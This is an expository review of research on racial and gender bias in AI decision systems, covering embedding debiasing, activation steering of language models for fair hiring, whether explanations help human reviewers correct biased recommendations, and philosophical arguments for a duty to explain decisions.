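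An activation's projection onto a direction measures how far the activation lies along it. The activation and the direction are both lists of numbers, and once the direction is scaled to length 1, the projection is the sum of the products of their matching entries. In two dimensions, for example, the activation (3, 1) has a projection of (3 × 0.6) + (1 × 0.8) = 2.6 onto the direction (0.6, 0.8).

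Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found a direction for gender in word vectors, an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. They compared ten pairs such as "she" and "he" and combined the differences into a single direction, g. From every word that ought to be neutral, they then subtracted its projection:

w′ = w − (w · g) g

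A second step made the two words in each pair equally distant from each neutral word. The vectors completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse" before the edit and "physician" after it. The share of the 150 best analogies that people judged stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%, while scores on standard benchmarks barely changed.

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that the edit had mostly hidden the bias. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 words with the strongest gender associations before the edit and trained a classifier on the edited vectors for 1,000 of them. The classifier predicted the original associations of the other 4,000 with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% for the unedited vectors. Gonen and Goldberg warned that a résumé classifier could learn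 to favour men from the associations that remained.

### Erasing more than one direction

One response was to repeat the removal. The method in *Null It Out* (2020) trains a linear classifier, which predicts from a weighted sum of the numbers, to detect the attribute. It then removes the direction the classifier used and repeats both steps until no new linear classifier can detect the attribute. This can destroy a lot of useful information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that removing just one direction, the difference between the groups' averages, hid the attribute about as well as 35 rounds of the earlier method and disturbed the other words less.

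*LEACE* (2023) explains why the averages matter. It proves that, by the usual measures of error in training, no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if the groups have the same average activation, and that some classifier can if they do not. It also gives the smallest edit that makes the averages equal:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall average, W rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part correlated with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

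In predicting people's occupations from their biographies, this edit cut the typical gap between men's and women's true positive rates from 0.198 to 0.084 and lowered accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when the researchers refitted the occupation classifier to the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158.

Equal averages also don't prevent a nonlinear classifier from telling the groups apart. Suppose that, along some direction, every man is at 0, half the women are at −1 and the other half are at +1. Both groups average 0, but a rule based on distance from 0 separates them perfectly. *LEACE* conjectures that blocking every such rule without damaging the rest of the representation requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

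### Instructions that fail in realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied this line of work to hiring. They took 120 real information technology résumés, dropped nine very long ones, and made versions of the rest with names and pronouns suggesting a Black or white man or woman. They then asked eight models whether to interview each candidate. Four were commercial: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anyone can download the internals of the other four: Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3.

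Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. The shortest reminded the model that discrimination is illegal. Another warned of legal consequences and prohibited both favouring and penalising historically disadvantaged groups. A third told the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions, and the last was a long statement of the principles of fair hiring.

With a simple prompt, these instructions kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero, but gaps appeared when Karvonen and Marks added the sort of detail a real employer might include. When the prompt included Meta's name, its locations and a description of its culture from its careers page, Mistral's gap in favour of Black candidates grew from 2 to 11 percentage points, and the commercial models developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in any condition, averaged over the four instructions, was 12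 points. The gaps always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

The gaps were about as large after Karvonen and Marks cut the favorable passages about varied backgrounds from Meta's page, so those passages don't seem to explain the direction of the gaps. Company descriptions from General Motors and Palantir produced them too. The effects of other changes to the prompt were equally hard to predict. Asking the commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning removed the racial gap, but it came back when the models were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer who tests one version of a prompt therefore learns rather little about how a model will treat candidates under another.

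The models still showed bias when résumés had no names. In another test, Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymised résumés, listing membership of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges.

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or sex, so the bias was unverbalized. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet, using its longer trained reasoning, changed its decision when the candidate's identity changed. That reasoning never mentioned the candidate's identity either. One résumé described about 20 years of government and military IT work. The model accepted it from "Tamika Williams", treating the skills as transferable, but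 rejected it from "Todd Baker", citing the government background and a lack of experience in modern technology companies.

### Moving activations to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks then edited the four open models. They first collected activations from short invented scenarios, such as credit decisions, that named people from each group. For each layer they computed

d = (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + ε)

where r₊ and r₋ are the two groups' average activations, σ is the standard deviation of each number and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Scaling d to length 1 gives the direction u. The target is the midpoint between the groups' projections:

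b = ½(r₊ · u + r₋ · u)

While the model reads a résumé, the edit replaces each activation v with

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Suppose the average projection onto the direction u is 3 for white names and 1 for Black names, so the target b is 2. If one candidate's activation has a projection of 3.4, the edit subtracts 1.4 times u to bring it down to 2. If another's has a projection of 0.8, the edit adds 1.2 times u to bring it up to 2. The two activations now have the same projection onto u, and their components perpendicular to u are unchanged. The procedure runs for race and sex together, at every word and every layer.

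Bolukbasi and colleagues would have moved both activations to 0, a value typical of neither group. In early trials, setting the projections to 0 left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, but setting them to the midpoint worked.

The midpoint can also be used without knowing which group a model favours, which can change between generations. Gao and colleagues found that OpenAI's models favoured white names in 2023, slightly favoured Black names in 2024, and showed no significant gap in 2026.

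After the edit, bias in the realistic prompts was typically under 1% and always below 2.5%. The edit also reduced the bias from college names, although Karvonen and Marks had derived the directions from people's names. This is fairly good evidence that the models were inferring race from the colleges and not just reacting to prestige.

### What the edit costs

The table shows each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and the share of candidates it accepted in a realistic prompt.

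| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

General ability fell negligibly in two of the models and noticeably in Gemma-3 12B. On the simple prompts, which showed little bias to begin with, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

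Karvonen and Marks attribute the larger shifts in acceptance rates under realistic prompts mainly to the correction of bias. That explanation is doubtful for Gemma-3 12B, whose acceptance rate rose by 13.5 percentage points after the edit. If a model accepts 60% of one group and 48% of another group of equal size, raising the second group's rate to 60% adds only 6 points to the overall rate. The edit probably also made Gemma-3 12B more likely to accept candidates regardless of group.

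Neither figure shows whether an edited model still picks the better candidates. Testing that would require a record of who was qualified, which the résumés did not include. The prompts also lacked detailed job descriptions, and the study covered only two races and two sexes.

### Hidden signals in models that look fair

A model can pass a paired-input audit and still represent race internally. In a preliminary paper, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Gemma-3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.3% of the applications with white names and 27.1% of those with Black names. Inside the model, however, the difference between the two groups' average activations grew from layer to layer and collapsed only at the last one.

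To test whether this difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann multiplied it by up to 40 and added it to the activations in the middle layers. At the highest setting, nearly all of 32 approved applications with white names became rejections. Applying the difference in the opposite direction to rejected applications with Black names rarely produced an approval. In Qwen2.5, another open model, decisions on applications with Black names were easier to change. Differences between names from the same racial group had much weaker effects, so the model was responding to more than an unfamiliar name.

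The natural difference is only about 1% of the size of the activations, so multiplying it by 40 creates a state that no real application would produce. The experiment therefore shows that the signal can change decisions, but not that it normally does. But Tripathy and Buckmann also produced large racial gaps by rewording the instructions without naming any race, and by retraining a tiny part of the model. A deployer who changes the prompt or adapts the model after an audit may therefore bring back a bias the audit did not find.

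Finding a direction also does not amount to finding the mechanism. Tripathy and Buckmann tried sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features that people can try to label, and found no feature for race. Karvonen and Marks used the same kind of tool and did find features related to race and sex. Models with more of these features seemed to become more biased in realistic prompts, but there were too few models to be confident of the link.

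Bias may also act through a direction that an employer wants to keep, such as expertise, so the direction can't simply be erased. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identifies an expertise direction by comparing relevant and irrelevant résumés, examines it by race and gender, and finds that moving activations along it changes hiring decisions in every model tested.

### Limits on where the method works

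An employer who rents a commercial model usually cannot edit its activations. Karvonen and Marks showed that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were biased but could not repair the models. The developers could, because they have the weights, the parameters that determine what a model computes.

The developer also has to know what to remove. Computing a direction takes two sets of examples that differ in the attribute. These are easy to assemble for race as suggested by names, but harder for a preference nobody has noticed, such as a lending model's preference for formal writing. Developers therefore still need an audit to find a bias before they can use this method to repair it.

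A direction that works in one setting may fail in another. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, studied two much smaller models on invented university and job applications. They searched for a part of the activations that, when swapped between two applicants, would change the decision as swapping their names did. In Gemma 2B, the best results came from a space of 500 dimensions out of 2,048, far more than a single direction. Replacing each applicant's values in that space with the average over four racial groups cut bias by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring. Telling the same model not to discriminate raised its hiring bias by 137%.

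Editing the race space found for admissions also worked for hiring. But when the applicant's details came as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the edit lowered the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. When the application stated the applicant's race outright, the edit reduced bias hardly more than averaging the entire layer across applicants, so little of the reduction was specific to the race space.

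Karvonen and Marks knew of these failures and deliberately derived their directions from texts unlike the résumés they tested. Their success shows that an edit can carry over to new prompts, but the reason theirs did is unclear because their models, prompts and editing method all differed from Nguyen and Tan's. An employer would have to repeat the audit for each model and each substantial change of prompt.

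### When the groups really differ

Some answers should depend on the attribute. A model that could not distinguish men from women would get the question about the American draft wrong, and in some medical settings a patient's group helps predict risk. The edit operates only while the model is running, so a deployer can use it for screening résumés and switch it off for other tasks.

Differences in qualifications between groups are harder to deal with. Isley, Gaebler and Goel point out in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) that if a representation contained no information about group membership, any selection based on it would on average select from each group in proportion to its size. In the earlier hiring example, where half of group A and a quarter of group B were qualified, an employer using such a representation could reject qualified people from group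 A while accepting unqualified people from group B.

Equalizing group averages while keeping information about qualifications brings group information back in another form. Suppose one number in the activations is 4 for qualified applicants and 0 for everyone else. It averages 2 in group A, where half the applicants are qualified, and 1 in group B, where a quarter are. Adding 1 for everyone in group B makes the averages equal. But qualified applicants now have 4 in group A and 5 in group B, so the number reveals the group among equally qualified people.

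He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a general version of this for linear methods. If an attribute is associated with the outcome a system is meant to predict, no edit can equalise the group averages both overall and among people with the same outcome while keeping a linear signal of the outcome. They therefore remove only the group differences among people with the same outcome. On chest X-rays, this restored most of the accuracy lost with *LEACE* and hid the attribute among people with the same outcome about as well as *LEACE* did. Their data are images, and the method needs a reliable record of outcomes, which employers often lack.

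### Deciding from stated criteria

A developer can also build a system that receives only relevant criteria, instead of removing race or sex from a rich representation. Concept bottleneck models first score a set of concepts that people have defined, then predict from those scores alone. Isley and colleagues built something similar for a master's programme in public policy. With its admissions staff, they wrote 396 criteria on subjects such as coursework, work experience and letters of recommendation. Language models scored each application on every criterion. Isley and colleagues call the resulting set of scores a rubric embedding, and they used a simple statistical model to predict the admissions score from it.

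Isley and colleagues tested it on 1,112 real applications, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated those scores as correct and corrupted them to imitate biased historical records, adding b points on average for men and subtracting b for women. They then trained models on the corrupted scores and compared male and female versions of the same application.

For a model that used ordinary embeddings, whose numbers have no set meaning, they derived

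bias = baseline bias + 2b × D

where D is how much the estimated probability that the applicant is a man rises when the application presents a man instead of a woman. It was 0.91, because the embeddings revealed gender almost perfectly. With b at 2.5 and a baseline of −0.64, the predicted advantage for men is −0.64 + 2 × 2.5 × 0.91, or about 3.9 points. Almost no women remained in the top 20% of applicants.

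The negative baseline means the model favoured women slightly even when trained on the original scores. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings missed some relevant qualifications that were more common among women, and that the model used gender as a proxy for them. They offer the same possible explanation for the bias of Amazon's résumé screener, which most people attribute to biased hiring records.

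Hiding names, pronouns and similar cues before computing the embeddings removed only some of the information about gender. A classifier could still rank a random man as more likely to be male than a random woman 81.3% of the time, down from 99.6% before the cues were hidden. Guessing would achieve 50%. With the rubric, the figure was 61.7%. Models based on the rubric showed virtually no bias in the paired test at any value of b, and the groups of applicants they selected were the most gender-balanced and had the highest original scores.

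The comparison somewhat favours the rubric, because the programme's staff helped write it and the programme's own scores were treated as the correct answers. Measured by applicants' earlier grades and test scores, the rubric did well but was not always best. A language model still reads the essays and letters, and its scores for essay quality could penalise dialect. Changing the gender cues barely affected the results, but that test would not reveal a dialect penalty.

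Biased records can distort the weights of legitimate criteria too. Isley and colleagues simulated past scores that unfairly rewarded degrees in economics, business and engineering, fields in which most students were men. The rubric model still passed the paired test, but because degree subject was one of its criteria, the quality of the applicants it selected fell as the unfair reward grew. A reader could see how much weight the model gave to an economics degree, but would need other evidence to judge whether that weight was deserved.

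## Do explanations help human reviewers correct bias?

Many employers leave the final decision to a person, and some laws require human oversight. Experiments so far give little support to the hope that reviewers who can see the reasons for recommendations will override the wrong recommendations and keep the right ones. Explanations changed how often people overrode recommendations, and sometimes which group benefited, but didn't clearly make people better at recognising mistakes.

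### What good review requires

Researchers call reliance appropriate when a reviewer follows correct recommendations and overrides incorrect ones. The number of overrides is not enough to measure this. Suppose software gets 80 of 100 decisions right. On average, a reviewer who overrides 20 of them at random will fix 4 mistakes and create 16 new ones, so accuracy falls to 68%. If the 20 overrides include 12 of the mistakes, the reviewer creates 8 new ones, and accuracy rises to 84%.

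Reviewers also need a view of the case that doesn't come from the software. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 American recruiters who used generative AI. The recruiters believed they had the final say, but they were using AI to define what a job required, write the criteria for judging interviews and summarise what candidates said. A recruiter who overrules the software about a candidate may therefore still be applying standards the software generated. Interviews cannot measure how much this changes decisions, but an explanation of a single score would not reveal the problem.

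### The same recommendations with different highlights

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether highlighted words help reviewers. They recruited 600 members of the public online. Each participant read 14 short biographies, saw a model's recommendation for each, and decided whether it described a professor or a teacher. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer. Recruiters face a similar task when they search the web for candidates.

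The researchers trained two simple models. One used only words relevant to the jobs, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd". The other used only words that predict gender, including "husband", "wife" and pronouns, but also "dance" and "engineering". They chose biographies on which the two models agreed, so every participant saw the same recommendations. One group saw the job-related words highlighted, another saw the gendered words highlighted, and a third saw no highlights. The highlights came from LIME, the attribution method described earlier.

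The recommendations were wrong for six biographies, always in line with stereotypes. The models labelled three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors. Anyone who followed every recommendation would have mislabelled three of the four women professors and none of the men professors.

Neither kind of highlight made participants more accurate. They were right 59.5% of the time with no highlights, 56.9% with job-related words highlighted and 58.0% with gendered words highlighted, and the differences were not significant. Participants overrode more recommendations when gendered words were highlighted than when job-related ones were, but the ratio of good overrides to bad ones did not improve.

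The highlights did change the gap in mistakes between women and men. Without highlights, participants mistook 41.3% of women professors for teachers, compared with 21.9% of men, a gap of about 19 points. Gendered highlights cut this gap to 9.7 points, while job-related highlights widened it. The gap for teachers mistaken for professors was also 19 points without highlights, and it too narrowed with gendered highlights and widened with job-related ones.

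Fairness can improve even when accuracy does not. Suppose a model labels 50 women professors and 50 women teachers as teachers. A reviewer who notices that the model relies on "she" overrides 20 more of these labels at random. On average, this corrects 10 professors' labels and makes 10 teachers' labels wrong, so the total number of mistakes stays the same. But fewer women professors are now labelled as teachers, and more women teachers are labelled as professors, a mistake that had mostly favoured men. The gap between the sexes shrinks for both kinds of mistake, although the reviewer is no better at telling professors from teachers.

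The participants' opinions of the model followed the same pattern. On a five-point scale, they rated its fairness at 3.53 on average when they saw job-related words and 2.54 when they saw gendered ones. Those who rated it lowest had overridden 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who rated it highest, and had made more good overrides as well as more bad ones. Participants rated the model after making their decisions, so some may have called it unfair because they had already disagreed with it.

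For an employer, the job-related highlights are probably more worrying. The recommendations were just as biased as in the other groups, but people were less inclined to correct them because the highlighted words looked legitimate. A résumé screener whose bias works through proxies would often produce highlights like these, especially if the employer has removed names and pronouns.

### When the bias works through a proxy

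In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) compared open bias with bias through a proxy. Their 350 participants predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time. The loans were real, but the researchers invented each applicant's gender and university. They trained some models on gender and others on university, which was a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges. In each set of ten applicants, the model predicted that 60% of the men and 40% of the women would repay, an impact ratio of 0.67.

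Some participants saw a bar chart of how much each feature had raised or lowered the prediction. When one of the bars was gender, they rated the model as much less fair than participants without a chart did. When one of the bars was university, the chart made no significant difference to their fairness ratings. But in both conditions, participants with charts made less equal decisions and accepted fewer women, by 13 percentage points in the gender condition and 7 in the university condition.

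Their comments suggest that this happened because the chart gave people a reason to accept the model's recommendation. Without a chart, people judged colleges by what they already knew, but with one, some repeated the model's assessment and said that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

Halfway through, the researchers told every participant that the model had failed the four-fifths rule. Some of those in the university condition also learned which colleges were associated with women. The table shows how the average impact ratio changed.

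| Comparison | Model used gender | Model used university |
|---|---|---|
| Chart, compared with no chart | −0.13 (significant) | −0.10 (significant) |
| Chart, after learning of the bias | +0.09 | +0.10 (significant) |
| Chart, after also learning which colleges were associated with women | – | +0.16 (significant) |
| Chart and fullest disclosure, compared with neither | +0.01 | +0.03 |

The disclosures mostly undid the harm that the chart had caused. Participants who had both made decisions about as unequal as those of participants who had neither. Disclosure without a chart made participants more aware of the proxy but did not significantly change the ratio. The disclosure also told participants that decision makers should follow the four-fifths rule, so some of its effect may have come from that instruction rather than the information.

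The charts also raised measured accuracy, by 4 percentage points in the gender condition and 2 in the university condition. This is weak evidence that the charts improved people's decisions. Goyal and colleagues had built a link between gender and repayment into the data and used it to estimate who would repay, so people could score somewhat higher by copying the bias.

The loan experiment shows that people can spot a bias without correcting it. Even after the disclosure, one participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

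### How closely people follow biased recommendations

A recommendation may influence a reviewer even without an explanation. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) measured this in *No Thoughts Just AI*, a study of hiring with 528 members of the public and 1,526 usable scenarios. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were qualified and had work histories of very similar quality; two were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified. The recommendations were simulated and came without explanations, so the experiment tests the effect of biased advice, not the effect of explaining it.

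With no recommendations, people chose both white candidates about half the time for high-status jobs such as sales engineer. This rose to 90% when the software recommended only the two white candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended only the candidates who were not white. Participants also followed milder biases, which the researchers had based on tests of real language models. For high-status jobs, software that favoured white candidates 74% of the time led people to favour them 75% of the time.

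The software's recommendations influenced even people who called them poor. For high-status jobs, advice that strongly favoured candidates who were not white made this group about 45 percentage points less likely to choose a mostly white shortlist. Hiring experience made no clear difference. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status before the task seemed to shift choices away from stereotypes by about 13 points, but none of the direct comparisons was significant.

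The 90% figure comes from an experiment in which participants had to choose three candidates from a group with about equal qualifications, so they gave up nothing by following the recommendation. Someone who accepted both recommended white candidates also had to choose one of the others. The experiment shows that people let software decide between similar candidates, but not that they would accept a much worse candidate on its advice. Even so, this deference is a serious problem when hundreds of similar applicants compete for a few interviews.

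Professional recruiters with more time may do better. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, over 27 months and 58,765 vacancies. For each vacancy, a model compared the text of the job advertisement with people's CVs and suggested 100 candidates. Recruiters could use this list and then search for more candidates, or ignore it and do their own search. They could not see candidates' names, photos or gender.

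Kaya and Bogers calculated the share of women in the CV database whom recruiters contacted, and divided it by the same share for men. The ratio would have been 0.699 if recruiters had contacted only the model's top candidates. It was 0.813 when they ignored the model's list and 0.854 when they used the list and then searched. This is the most encouraging result for human review, and it comes from real work. Recruiters saw no explanation of the model's choices, yet their lists were more balanced than the model's.

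The combination's effect is harder to measure because recruiters chose when to use the list. They often based this choice on the job's difficulty and industry, so the vacancies with and without the list may have differed. Comparing candidates within the vacancies where recruiters used the list avoids this problem. In those vacancies, the model's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710, compared with 0.791 for the candidates recruiters contacted from the list and 0.876 for those they found by searching afterwards.

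The main ratios also compare all women and men in the database, not only those qualified for each job. If employers posted many vacancies in fields with few women, the ratio would be low even if recruiters chose perfectly. Kaya and Bogers can therefore show only that the recruiters' choices were more balanced, not that the recruiters corrected wrong recommendations.

The Danish and American results are compatible. The Danish recruiters could search a large database and did not have to choose from five people in four minutes. They also saw fewer obvious signs of gender, while the American résumés clearly indicated race. Either difference could make people less likely to copy the software's bias. But professional experience alone may not be enough to prevent copying. Kaya and Bogers cite a study by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters performed worse than inexperienced ones when they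 received higher-quality AI assistance.

### Showing reviewers the size of the bias

Highlights and feature charts leave reviewers to work out how unfair a system is. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) showed reviewers this directly in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. Their 48 non-expert American participants decided whether to grant parole to people described in records from the COMPAS data. The researchers copied each criminal history across race and sex, so that neither was linked to reoffending, and added photographs.

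Each participant made decisions alone, with recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of racial bias, in an order that varied between participants. A line on the chart showed which race the system favoured and how strongly, measured by the difference in precision between races. Precision here is the share of people predicted to reoffend who did. Bars showed how much each feature contributed to the difference. A short video explained how to read the chart.

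Average gaps between races and between sexes were smallest with the chart. The race gap in accuracy, for example, was 26.6 points when people decided alone, 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with the chart. Daish and colleagues found significant differences across the three conditions on seven of their ten measures of unequal treatment. They call the chart's advantage over plain recommendations marginal in the abstract but significant in the conclusion.

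There is a serious problem with these comparisons. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the chart. The researchers computed the gap between groups for each person, ignored its direction and averaged the results. Under this measure, even someone with no bias will usually show a gap by chance, and it will tend to be larger when there are fewer decisions. For a person who decides by tossing a coin, with n decisions for each race, the expected gap is approximately

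1/√(πn)

The table compares the exact expected gap for coin tosses with the reported race gap in how often participants denied parole.

| Condition | Decisions per race | Reported gap | Expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4 | 27.1 points | 27.3 points |
| With recommendations | 8 | 18.8 points | 19.6 points |
| With recommendations and bias chart | 16 | 14.4 points | 14.0 points |

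The figures are nearly identical, so the number of decisions alone could explain nearly all of this improvement. This doesn't prove that the chart had no effect, since real participants were not tossing coins. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the study and judged that the unequal numbers had an insignificant effect, but the comparison with coin tosses makes that hard to accept. A study with the same number of decisions in every condition would be a much better test.

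Overall accuracy stayed at about 60% in all three conditions. Precision rose from 45.3% when participants decided alone to 53.5% with recommendations and 62.8% with the chart, which is the best sign that they might have become better at recognising who would reoffend. But half of the people in the records reoffended, and on such a set, 60% accuracy implies a precision above 50% when all decisions are counted together. The 45.3% figure may therefore result from averaging across participants who each denied parole only a few times.

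The chart and the recommendations were also simulated. The recommendations were right exactly half the time, and the researchers generated the chart's bias figures at random. The chart therefore couldn't help participants identify wrong recommendations. At most, it could have made them more careful. The gaps between men and women also shrank, although the chart covered only race. Either greater care or the larger number of decisions could explain this.

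Participants agreed with the recommendations 58.9% of the time without the chart and 56.6% with it, but the difference was not significant. They identified the amount of bias correctly 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. The system's score on a standard usability scale also fell from 72.8 to 65.2. Parole records consist mostly of short entries such as age and number of previous crimes, so reviewers of long résumés might respond differently.

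### What the reviewers could learn

These experiments had different results on fairness partly because the participants learned different things. The table leaves out the studies by Wilson and by Kaya and Bogers, which did not test explanations.

| Experiment | What the explanation revealed | Inequality between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Schoeffer and colleagues, job-related words | Apparently good reasons | Increased |
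| Schoeffer and colleagues, gendered words | Use of gender | Decreased |
| Goyal and colleagues, chart with gender | Use of gender alongside other reasons | Increased |
| Goyal and colleagues, chart with university | A proxy that people could take for a good reason | Increased |
| Daish and colleagues, bias chart | Size and direction of a simulated bias | Decreased, perhaps only because people made more decisions |

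People do not always correct a bias they can see. Gendered highlights reduced gender inequality in the biographies, but a chart that included gender increased it in the loans. The difference is most likely due to the other information people could see. The gendered highlights gave no job-related reason for the recommendation, so it was easy to reject. The loan chart also showed the applicant's occupation, employment status and loan size, and one participant supported a prediction of late payment for a woman because there were so many negatives "aside from gender".

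The tasks also differed. A biography contains a lot of evidence about whether someone is a professor, and most people know the stereotype that professors are men. A loan profile with a handful of features gives an untrained person much less evidence, so the model's weights may have seemed more authoritative. The researchers also used different measures, comparing error rates in the biography experiment and acceptance rates in the loan experiment. No single experiment varied all these factors, so we can't tell how much each one contributed.

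A typical explanation of a hiring decision would probably look more like the loan chart than the gendered highlights, because a model that penalises a women's college will usually give weight to experience and skills too. A recruiter who sees all of these factors may find enough good reasons to accept a biased recommendation.

None of the explanations identified which recommendations were wrong. Knowing that a system favours men gives a recruiter a reason to reconsider every rejected woman, but does not show which of them it should have accepted. Barach's audit comes closer because it flags the individual decisions that a model's bias has changed, but the recruiter must still judge whether each flagged applicant is qualified.

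Employers can test reviewers before relying on them. Schoeffer and colleagues recommend measuring how explanations affect people's decisions instead of asking whether the system seems fair. An employer could mix past applications with well-established outcomes into the normal workload, attach some deliberately wrong recommendations, and count good and bad overrides separately for each group. If both kinds rise together when reviewers see explanations, the explanations are changing how much reviewers trust the software without helping them find its mistakes.

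## What do developers and deployers owe the people affected?

Organisations may owe people explanations even if explanations do little to help reviewers correct bias. A rejected applicant might want to know the reason so that she can do better next time or object to the decision, or because an organisation with power over her should have to justify itself. Philosophers have developed each of these reasons into an argument for a duty to explain. The arguments give good support to a duty to disclose the criteria for a decision and the reasons for using them, but much less to a duty to reveal how a model works internally. Developers and deployers also have duties, such as testing and repair, that no explanation can fulfil.

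### Reasons for planning and self-defence

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model for rating school teachers and used the ratings to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the teachers couldn't find anyone to explain the results. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) compares people in this position to Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and execute without stating the charge. K. can't obey rules he doesn't know, and he can't show that the accusation is mistaken.

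K. lacks what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, which consists of having a say in the rules, planning how to meet them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. It matters most in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid. Vredenburgh holds that an interest like this supports a right if the interest is important and under threat, if the right would protect it better than the alternatives, and if the burden is tolerable, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject the arrangement.

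Planning and objecting call for different explanations. To plan, an applicant needs to know what people in general can do to succeed, such as earning a certificate that makes them better at the job. To object, she needs to know the rule and the main reasons for it. Neither requires knowing the model's internals or exactly how it processed her application.

Knowing the general rule a system follows can help people challenge its decisions. An Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments assumed that people earned their annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six therefore appeared to earn $1,000 every fortnight, and to have claimed benefits wrongly while out of work. Once campaigners publicised this method, people could dispute their debts without knowing the details of their own cases.

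Evidence that something went wrong is often less useful than a reason. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. All the applications involved personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh doubts that most applicants would have known what to do with the same information. Someone who learns that her credit score cost her a job may not know that employers use it as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a poor one. Vredenburgh therefore argues that people should also have free access to experts who could interpret the reasons and compare many similar cases.

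Vredenburgh leaves open how many hiring decisions the right covers, but defends the American practice of requiring employers to justify themselves once there is statistical evidence of discrimination. This practice seems reasonable for a single employer, since an applicant can usually apply elsewhere. It is less reasonable if many employers use the same model, because one fault in the model could shut her out of a whole occupation.

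Cordasco and Véliz (2026) argue that self-advocacy can't support a general right to detailed explanations. Such explanations are useful only if they are true and people can check them. But employers often discover what makes a good candidate as they go, and Cordasco and Véliz think requiring true and checkable explanations in such cases would make decisions worse. They consider legality, fairness and trust better grounds for demanding detail.

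In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reject even a general right to a high-level explanation of a whole system. They argue that explanations are usually superfluous, impossible to obtain or worse than other ways of protecting people. Sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare to support a right. Their argument is a serious objection to a universal right, but a weaker one to asking an employer to disclose criteria it has already written down, because doing so takes little effort and even a modest benefit would justify it.

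### Justifying power

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, bases the duty to explain decisions on power rather than on the interests of the person judged. Power here means being able to shape other people's prospects, options or beliefs when they can't do the same to you. Lazar argues that even power used for good ends conflicts with freedom, equality and collective self-government, unless the people who hold it follow proper procedures and have the right to exercise it. Those they govern must be able to check both conditions, so the powerful must be able to explain their decisions.

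In one of Lazar's examples, a town has a computer choose 100 litter constables at random, notify only them, and keep no record. If a stranger then claims to be a constable and orders you to pick up litter, nobody can confirm the claim, and it is hard to see why you should obey. The town tried to give the constables authority but failed because it did so in secret.

On this view, organisations owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the person judged. They need not explain every decision, but must be able to explain any of them on request, in terms a reasonably competent citizen can follow. Lazar wants explanations to show which rules and evidence a system used, whether it treated like cases alike, whether a trivial change would have altered the result, and which people contributed to it. Most of this information is procedural, so an organisation could provide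 much of it without understanding the model's internals.

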